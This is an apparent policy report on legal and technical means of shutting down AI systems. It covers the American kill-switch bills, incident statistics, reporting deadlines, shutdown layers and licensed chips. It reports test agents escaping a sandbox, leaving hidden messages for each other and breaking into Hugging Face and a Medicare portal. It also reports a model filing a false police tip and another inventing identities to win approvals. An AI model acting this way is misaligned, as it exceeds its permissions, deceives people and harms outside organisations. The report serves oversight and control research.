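| Sunday 14 June, 5:21 p.m. | The company asks the Secretary to reconsider |
| Friday 19 June | If the company used its full 48 hours, the Secretary decides within five days |
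| Tuesday 11 August | The company's last day to ask a federal appeals court to review the order |

The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders. If the Secretary does not reply within the five days, the appeal counts as refused. An official can therefore reject an appeal without reading it or giving reasons.

A company has 60 days to challenge an order in court and could do so on the first day, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill doesn't remove that power, so a quick request for a suspension would probably matter more than the final judgment. In June the whole affair was over in 18 days. Only the company under the order has a right to this review, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable, would have to find another legal route.

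The Act's largest omission is a rule on restarting. An order has no expiry date, and the Secretary never has to state what the company must fix. A developer that had repaired the fault could only ask for permission and wait.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, outlined in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), handles this much better. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, so a model could stay offline for up to 135 days before the government had to make a new finding. Each order would have to list the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to withdraw it once the developer met them or the risk had passed.

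Sobel's amendment also has restart conditions, but the operator has to prove that its safeguards work before it can resume. The choice between these approaches depends on which error is worse. If the government carries the burden of proof and is slow, a dangerous model restarts by default, whereas a hostile official can keep finding the proof inadequate if the company carries it. It seems reasonable to combine the two by having the government renew its finding at fixed dates and requiring the company to supply the evidence that only it holds.

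### Whether the fines are large enough

A company that broke an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 11% of its daily revenue. If it had defied an order for the entire quarter, it would have owed at most $1.84 billion.

Total revenue overstates a company's incentive to disobey, because obeying would cost it only what it earned from the model in question. Still, a leading developer's main model could plausibly earn more than $20 million a day after running costs, which would exceed the fine. A fine set above the income from the stopped model would remove the incentive for companies of any size.

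The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion for a company with revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The American daily fine would take 102 days to reach that amount, so it is a weaker penalty for a company that defies an order briefly.

The Attorney General could also sue under the Kill Switch Act, and a company that ignored a judge's order would be in contempt of court. The FRONTIER Act has a lower daily fine, $10 million per violation, but makes wilful violations a crime. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, gives the maximum criminal penalty as a $1 million fine and ten years in prison. Executives can't treat a prison sentence as a business expense, as they can a corporate fine. Anthropic obeyed the June order within five hours under a threat of civil and criminal penalties, although it had other reasons to comply.

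One clause could considerably weaken the Kill Switch Act's penalties. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The bill makes no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed when officials needed it could have a month to repair it and avoid up to $600 million in fines. The 30-day period is sensible for a late report or a faulty log, but Congress should exclude emergency orders from it.

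### Political misuse

A government could use a power to switch off AI to punish a company or silence a service that people use to get information. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that such a switch would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if a government abused it. Congress considered a similar power over the internet in 2010, but supporters of the idea gave up partly because of fears for free speech.

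The June order gives practical grounds for this worry. Rasser notes that a senior Pentagon official had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex", and that an observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor. The government may have had a sound technical case as well, but it published too little for anyone to judge. The Cato Institute saw the shortage of known facts as itself a troubling sign for the rule of law.

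A shutdown power could be misused, so the law should be written carefully, but that risk is a weak reason to have no law. The government acted in June without a statute made for the purpose, so rejecting the Kill Switch Act would not take the power away. The main test of a new law is whether it would make a bad order harder to give than it is now.

The Kill Switch Act does rather poorly on that test. It requires the Secretary to determine that an incident occurred but not to give the company written evidence. Congress would get a report on each order, but the Act sets no deadline for the report and does not require its publication. The Act also leaves other powers in place, so an official who could not meet its conditions for an order could still try export controls.

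The FRONTIER Act would close that route. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could get a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. But how well this works depends on the drafting of the rest of the bill. For example, the July text does not count a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a "frontier model", so officials could not use the new power against it and its developer would not have the new protections.

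Rasser proposes a separate agency to test the evidence. It would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, after which it could impose a temporary measure. Independent experts would then validate the finding, and the measure would lapse unless a written decision followed within 30 days. He argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would be comparing one claim with results it already had from testing the model before release.

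This procedure would have suited the June case well, because Amazon's researchers had described one technique that testers could have tried on Fable and on rival models over a weekend. It would work less well for a new behaviour that nobody had tested for. CAISI, the government testing unit that Rasser would build on, also had only about 30 staff in July.

Independence matters as much as deadlines. Rasser wants fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, published findings, limits on moving between the agency and industry, and public funding instead of company fees. The FRONTIER Act falls short of this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Act's main AI official, who would license the independent evaluators, without Senate confirmation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior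 Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Without one, companies can hide dangers more easily, and officials are more likely to rely on whichever executive calls them.

### A false baseline, a stolen switch and harm to infrastructure

Thierer also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety, which would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a fair worry about checklists, but it applies less to a shutdown duty, which does not certify that a model is safe and would leave developers liable for harm. The more likely failure is a switch that satisfies the rule on paper but doesn't work. The Kill Switch Act would have the department verify a shutdown only after an emergency order, whereas Sobel's amendment would require rehearsals beforehand.

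Thierer also argues that such rules would slow American companies while foreign ones carry on. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, disagrees and expects customers to prefer developers who can control their agents. Neither offers figures. Reason supports Thierer's view with the example of commercial drones, saying that years of American approval requirements let China take the market.

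Marlin raises a different danger, that criminals could steal a shutdown mechanism, hold it for ransom or fake an order. The bill reduces this risk by leaving the controls with each company. Homeland Security would have no shutdown control of its own and no access to the servers, so an attacker could not stop every model by breaking into one government office. Developers of hosted models can already shut them down, as Anthropic did, so the law would not give criminals a new target.

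A forged order is still a real possibility, especially in an emergency when staff have been told to act "as soon as practicable". The Act has no rule on how a company should check that an order is genuine. The department could require confirmation through a second channel, approval by two people at the company, and a record that neither can alter. These checks would take minutes, a small delay compared with the five hours the June shutdown took.

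Shutting down a model that a hospital or power company relies on could also do more damage than leaving it on. The Kill Switch Act mentions this risk in the wrong place. Homeland Security would have to consider critical infrastructure when it writes the general rule on shutdown capability, but the Secretary wouldn't have to consider who would lose service when ordering a shutdown. The order would only have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

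Anthropic's draft is unbalanced in the other direction. Hashim reports that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

A better rule would require the decision-maker to compare both harms in writing and choose the mildest measure that would work. On Rasser's scale of responses, for example, a narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, while a moderate risk of misuse would call for narrower access and better records. If safeguards on a highly dangerous ability failed, the government could restrict access until the developer fixed them. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats. Under such a rule, officials could have limited Fable to vetted users in June while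 they tested Amazon's claim.

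## How a government learns that a system must be stopped

Officials cannot act on an incident they have not heard about, however well the law defines when they can act. They learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on a call about something else. A government can also hear from the company that runs the system, outside evaluators, anyone the system has harmed, or the government's own testers. In 2026, warnings about AI agents came from all of these sources, and several came months late.

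### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The broadest evidence on this comes from Perez, who studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He used 80 incidents to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

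In 972 of the incidents, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. Perez does not count an apology, a later patch or a lawsuit as a stop, nor a withdrawal after the harm is over. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already over.

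Someone or something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private institution, such as the developer | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Agencies and courts together stopped systems 99 times, about once for every twelve incidents. The rarest type of stop was the automatic cutoff, which is the closest to a literal kill switch.

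Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 incidents. In 340 of them, a stop was available and nobody used it. In 506, the legal authority for a stop was missing, and in 126, the technology was missing. He found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle.

The balance between legal and technical gaps reverses for physical harm and for systems that act on their own.

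| Missing stops | Legal gap | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **By autonomy of the system** | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

A new statute would therefore have helped with most of these harms, but few of those that agentic systems caused. That conclusion rests on 35 cases, though, and Perez's agentic category includes driverless cars and patrol robots. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents like those OpenAI and Anthropic now sell.

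The coding is also fairly rough. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. The corresponding scores are 0.46 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although this measure tends to be low when most cases fall into one category. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance and decided the hard cases himself. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed the coding of five.

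He has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, and the split depends heavily on how he classed deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as legal gaps, while accepting that nobody can reliably screen for them in advance. Someone who gave that limitation more weight would class many of the 506 cases as technical gaps instead.

A database of harms is also weak evidence of how often stops succeed in general. If an engineer notices a fault and quietly switches a system off before it hurts anyone, the database is unlikely to include the case. The 80% rate covers only failures that became public, most of them recent.

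The categories also don't separate out incidents in which a government lacked information. If an agency could have stopped a system but never heard about the danger, the incident would presumably be among the 340 in which a stop was available and nobody used it. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows in much more detail how that can happen.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off, on machines that should have had no open route to the internet. The agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them with the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

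| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service | An OpenAI team saw some of this around the same time |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents probing the internal network and leaving each other messages | On-call responders, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and rebuilt it | OpenAI's responders, though their leaders did not see what the messages meant |
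| 8 July | A day after hacking tests resumed, agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the attack without knowing its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | Law enforcement and the public, but still not the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data | OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents |
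| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | OpenAI, which had not made the connection |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |

The best chance to prevent the break-in came on 27 June, two weeks before it happened, when OpenAI's staff traced the alert to the right test but let the test continue. They seem to have treated the July compromise mainly as a fault in the package service rather than as evidence about the models. They repaired the fault and reported it to the service's maker. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

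Hugging Face also had strong evidence, but of a different kind. It could see an autonomous agent at work on its servers and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Until 20 July, even officials with a perfect shutdown law would not have known which company to send the order to. A victim's report shows that some system must be stopped, but often only the developer's records can identify which one.

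### The Medicare portal and the false police tip

About three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, and no one in the Australian government noticed. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, after it could not get the data it was looking for from another agency. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records.

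Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the basis for Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show how slowly news of the breach reached the government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the agency's staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They found the email after almost 36 hours and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived.

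KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the Australian government was not confident it understood the agent's actions until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

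The Philadelphia police had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that the model's instructions ruled out logging in or buying anything but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in their records, marked as spam. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government agencies.

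Neither incident did much damage, but in both, the public body learned what an AI system had done to it only because the developer eventually chose to disclose it.

### Reporting deadlines

Legislators usually respond to late disclosure with a deadline. The three incidents suggest that a deadline would fix the smaller part of the problem.

| Incident | Days until the developer knew | Further days until it told the victim |
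|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, counted from 11 July | 9 | 0 |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 | At least 29 |
| Philadelphia police tip | 72 | 9 |

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on CounselStack. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, which would have shortened the twelve-week delay by about two weeks. The rule would not have changed the other two cases, because both developers told the victim well within 15 days of finding out.

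Most of the delay came before discovery, so developers need a duty to look for incidents as well as a duty to report them. A developer that never looks has nothing to report and breaks no deadline. Companies do find incidents when they look. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

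A reporting law also has to cover the right incidents. California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious of the three. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as injuries, deaths and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, and the break-in began during an evaluation. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries might reveal a worrying trend but would arrive far too late to help in an emergency.

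The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. If legislators do so, they will have to choose how early in an incident the duty to report begins. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, a 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. Early warning signs need a deadline of hours or a few days.

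A rule that requires companies to report early signs will also bring in many harmless reports, and officials can miss a real warning among them. A short first notice, with a fuller account to follow, would speed up reporting and remove the excuse that the company was still checking the facts. The receiving office needs staff who read the notices around the clock and can tell which ones matter, which Services Australia's public inbox clearly did not have.

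The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require "rapid" disclosure and independent evaluation of models, both enforced by a new regulator (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). In the US Senate, Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would create only a voluntary reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

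### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can find what a company has missed or would prefer not to mention, if it lets them look. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported that about 1,200 agents had found the hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and responded, Mission Local reports. That was probably the most useful question for a regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI to handle the next warning.

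In September Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside the companies permanently, and Altman committed OpenAI to the idea the same day. The terms that followed are better than those of the summer. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now have access similar to that of its own employees, and that it can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work within an agreed scope. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

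A right to publish makes it much harder for a company to hide a finding. But it works poorly in an emergency, because a report may be published weeks after the event and a redaction could remove the detail that officials need. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the state and banks cannot dismiss them, while these evaluators are there because the companies agreed to have them. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators a legally enforceable right to the evidence. Such a law could also let evaluators report urgent findings directly to the government.

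### Governments' own tests

A government that tests models itself depends less on what companies choose to tell it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading developers' models before release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a recent test in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software and invented identities to get people to approve its actions, without specific instructions to do either. Because the researchers were running the test themselves, they were able to halt it after about an hour without waiting for a report.

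The weak point is still access to the models, which companies show to American officials voluntarily. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that this arrangement would not stop a product still in testing. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Staffing is another limit. Lau and colleagues report that the director of CAISI, the American testing unit, left in July after three months in the job.

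The evidence may also be getting harder to collect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which the British institute published on 2 December, examines how well people can track what AI agents do and work out afterwards what happened. It finds that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening in frontier models, some faster than the institute had expected. If that continues, a clean test result will reassure officials less than it does now, and they will more often have to decide on incomplete evidence.

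### False alarms and late stops

Officials who wait for certainty will usually act too late, and officials who act on every warning will shut down a lot of harmless systems. A rough way to compare the two errors is to multiply the probability that the danger is real by the harm that an immediate stop would prevent. If the result is larger than the cost of stopping, the stop is worth making:

probability × harm prevented > cost of stopping

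Suppose the harm a system might cause is 100 times the harm done by stopping it. A stop is then justified whenever the danger is more than 1% likely. Of all the stops made at just over 1%, about 99 in 100 would be false alarms. Each would have been a reasonable decision, but most would look foolish afterwards. This calculation also ignores the possibility that companies, courts and the public may stop taking orders seriously after enough false alarms.

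China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, European regulators on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The regulators acted before the cause of the crashes was known, so they risked grounding a safe aircraft. They were right, and they had two public crashes to go on. An official who hears about a misbehaving AI agent may have only a log file and the developer's opinion of it.

The six-month halt to deepwater drilling in 2010 drove oil rigs out of the Gulf of Mexico, and one study that Perez cites estimates that the coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. Because a broad stop can do this much economic damage, a government needs much better evidence to order one than to pause a single rig for a week.

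Officials can therefore act on weaker evidence if the stop is narrow and short, and use the time to test the claim. On 27 June, OpenAI could have paused a single test run even if its staff thought a breakout very unlikely. This would have delayed its research by a few days. Four weeks later, the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

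## Carrying out a shutdown, from the app to the power supply

An order to stop an AI system takes effect only when someone revokes a password, shuts down a server or opens a circuit breaker. Perez lists six places where people can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Halting the agent at any one of them can leave something running elsewhere. None of the AI laws he surveyed covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

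It usually makes sense to start with the layer that affects the fewest other people and to go deeper only if that fails. The times below are rough estimates for companies that have prepared.

| Layer | Who acts | How fast | What else stops | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and permissions | The agent's operator, or the services it uses | Seconds to an hour | Very little | Records kept by those services |
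| The provider's service | The developer | Minutes to hours | Every product built on the model | Test requests through every sales channel |
| Cloud servers | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | Often the customer's other work | Usage and billing records |
| Network | The data centre's operator | Minutes | Other customers on the same connection | Traffic measured from outside |
| Power | The operator and the utility | Seconds to days, depending on backup | Everything on the same supply | Power draw, thermal images, inspection |
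| Chips | Whoever issues their licences | Days, using hardware nobody sells yet | All work on those chips | Licence records, inspection |

### Accounts, services and clouds

The quickest way to stop an agent is for its operator to revoke the passwords and digital keys that let it use email, databases or payment systems. Many services issue access tokens that stay valid for a fixed time, often an hour, so a session can continue after the password that opened it is revoked. An agent that loses one tool may also retry, switch to another tool or send the task by a different route. The operator therefore needs a complete list of the agent's keys.

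The services an agent uses can also cut it off. A bank, for example, can freeze the account it uses even if nobody can find the server that runs the agent. The bank's records are also better evidence that the agent has stopped than the operator's logs, which the agent may have had permission to change.

If the model itself is dangerous, the developer has to withdraw it. Anthropic did this within five hours of the June 2026 order. Officials can check the withdrawal by sending test requests through the developer's website, its programming interface and each company that resells the model. These tests show only whether the public has lost access, so officials also need to see the developer's server records to learn whether it is still using the model internally.

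A cloud company can suspend a customer's service when the developer refuses to shut down an AI system or has lost control of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware and the companies that run it. He classes this one as ready for use today because cloud companies already suspend customers routinely. They also record which chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power, because they bill for it.

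But those records don't necessarily identify the model. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. If 100 of a cloud's 10,000 jobs were AI training and the software was wrong 5% of the time about every kind of job, it would find 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when customers disguise their jobs. A cloud company told to stop one model may therefore need the developer to identify the right servers. Otherwise it has to suspend the developer's whole account, which may include the systems that monitor the model for misuse.

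### Network before power

A data centre's operator can disconnect some or all of its machines from the internet and leave them switched on. This keeps the logs and memory intact for investigators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that a system can be contained without being destroyed, as long as it can no longer operate freely. Disconnection doesn't stop computing inside the building, though, so a training run could continue.

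Cutting the power is a poor first step because the servers may keep running after the utility disconnects the site. Data centres have batteries and generators because their customers expect them to survive a power failure. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes how, during a grid fault, a data centre may stay connected, move part of its demand to local storage or disconnect completely.

To make sure a data centre is off, someone has to cut both the main and backup power, which means going to the site or having the operator's help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data centre also harms others who run important computing there, so it recommends keeping AI chips in separate buildings. An operator can instead unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors can confirm this with cameras. Measuring the building's power draw works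 well as a check only when everything stops, because the reading may barely change if the operator halts one model and gives its chips other work.

A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. When a large customer stops drawing power, the frequency and local voltage may rise, and if it reconnects quickly, both may fall. Officials would need to warn the utility's engineers before ordering several large sites off at once.

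*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists still harsher measures, including shutting down parts of the power grid, electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons. It lists these as research topics in case a system has spread beyond data centres, and says it is unclear whether they would work.

### What a safe state means

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's stop function to halt the system "in a safe state", but does not define the term. A reasonable definition is a state in which the system does nothing further and leaving it alone does not make matters worse. A chatbot reaches that state as soon as it stops answering.

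An agent may not be safe to restart after a sudden power cut. Suppose one is paying 1,000 invoices and someone cuts the power after about 600. The bank may have sent a few payments that the company's own records don't show, and the power cut may have corrupted the agent's log. If staff restart the agent before comparing the bank's records with the company's, it may pay some suppliers twice. Perez reports that many agents in use lack rollback, the ability to undo an unfinished change.

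Engineers at chemical plants deal with this problem in advance. They define a safe state for the process and install sensors, control logic and valves that bring it there when a reading crosses a threshold. In a common design, losing power moves the process towards its safe state. Attackers can also target the safety system itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

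Shutting down a machine can itself cause an accident. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire during the night, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air pressure slowly leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

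Railways also had to protect the trains behind a stalled one. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of the stalled train walked back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail at set distances. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously, treating the lack of a further signal as a sign of danger. Companies whose software depends on a stopped model need a similar warning, so that their systems pause instead of continuing without the model's answers.

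None of the AI laws Perez surveyed sets an order for a shutdown. For an agent that is misbehaving but not spreading, a sensible order would be:

1. Refuse new tasks.
2. Revoke the keys for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and deletions.
3. Copy the logs to storage that the agent cannot reach.
4. Finish, cancel or reverse the tasks under way.
5. Stop the agent's program, and then the model's servers if the model itself is the danger.
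6. Disconnect the network or the power only if people can no longer control the servers.

When an agent is breaking into other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the operator should cut its network access first, even though work will be lost.

### How concentrated frontier computing is

Very few companies make the chips that frontier AI needs. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips in the 14-nanometre class or finer. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced ones. Most AI services run on a few large cloud platforms.

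The sites are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. At 40% of their top speed, they would take about 29 days to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. No company can draw that much power for a month without its electricity supplier knowing. By comparison, training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

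The few companies that would receive a shutdown order have staff on duty around the clock and records of what each customer uses, so they can act quickly. Having so few companies involved helps most in stopping training runs and services with millions of users. Answering one user's requests takes far fewer chips, so a single overlooked site can keep a model running, and copies may run outside known data centres.

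The concentration may not last. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* cited forecasts in July 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Much of the new capacity may belong to the same owners, but there would still be more buildings to find. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. Ansari considers it unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. Chinese chipmakers are also catching up, though experts disagree about how fast.

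### What a government needs before a halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* sorts the tools for a coordinated halt into six groups and rates how ready the technology is. These are some of its ratings:

| Purpose | No technical hurdle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving AI chips into declared data centres | Hardware that proves a chip's location |
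| Controlling chipmaking | Spotting new factories | Restricting equipment and materials | Verifying control hardware in new chips |
| Controlling computing | Limits applied at the data centre | Deciding which data centres to monitor | Limits built into chips or software |
| Watching developers | Outside evaluations, whistleblowers | Auditors inside each company | Automated auditors |
| Keeping models from spreading | Limiting access and open releases | Protecting weights from theft | Models that run only on particular hardware |
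| Restricting research | Tracking key researchers | Banning dangerous lines of research | None listed |

These ratings cover technology and leave out political difficulty. Governments could easily track the movements of AI researchers, but this would be a serious intrusion on people who have broken no law. A government can also stop one hosted model without having everything on the list, if it knows where the model runs, can order those data centres to act, and is reasonably confident that nobody has stolen the weights.

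Most of what a government needs for that is available now, and most of it is administrative. It can require chip sellers to report deliveries, and it can register and inspect large data centres. The paper recommends starting international tracking soon, because every chip that leaves the factory unrecorded makes the register less complete.

The paper also describes emergency measures against a system that has escaped. Investigators could trace it through its internet address, and cloud and payment companies could require new customers to prove their identity so that the system could not rent more machines. But the paper warns that tracing it might be effectively impossible.

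### Chips that stop without a licence

All the methods so far depend on someone at the site obeying the order. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop by themselves unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown location.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which work as follows:

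1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if it is valid, raises its allowance.
5. Every authorised operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing an essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data.

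The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, there would be about 3.7 × 10^13 licences. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is roughly 1 in 10^25.

Thousands of blocks make the chip harder to unlock because a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

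Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken connection to the authority doesn't halt working chips. But a chip that had just received a licence could then run for days after the authority decided to stop it. Officials could stop the chips faster by cutting the power and refusing new licences, because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. The chips would then stay off even if someone restored the electricity.

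*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version, in which chips slow down when a licence expires, and Ansari cites a design that would cut performance to 1%. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes putting the licence check in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Ideally, an update could then add the check to chips already sold. Petrie considers firmware designs quicker to introduce but more vulnerable to a physical attack on a single weak point.

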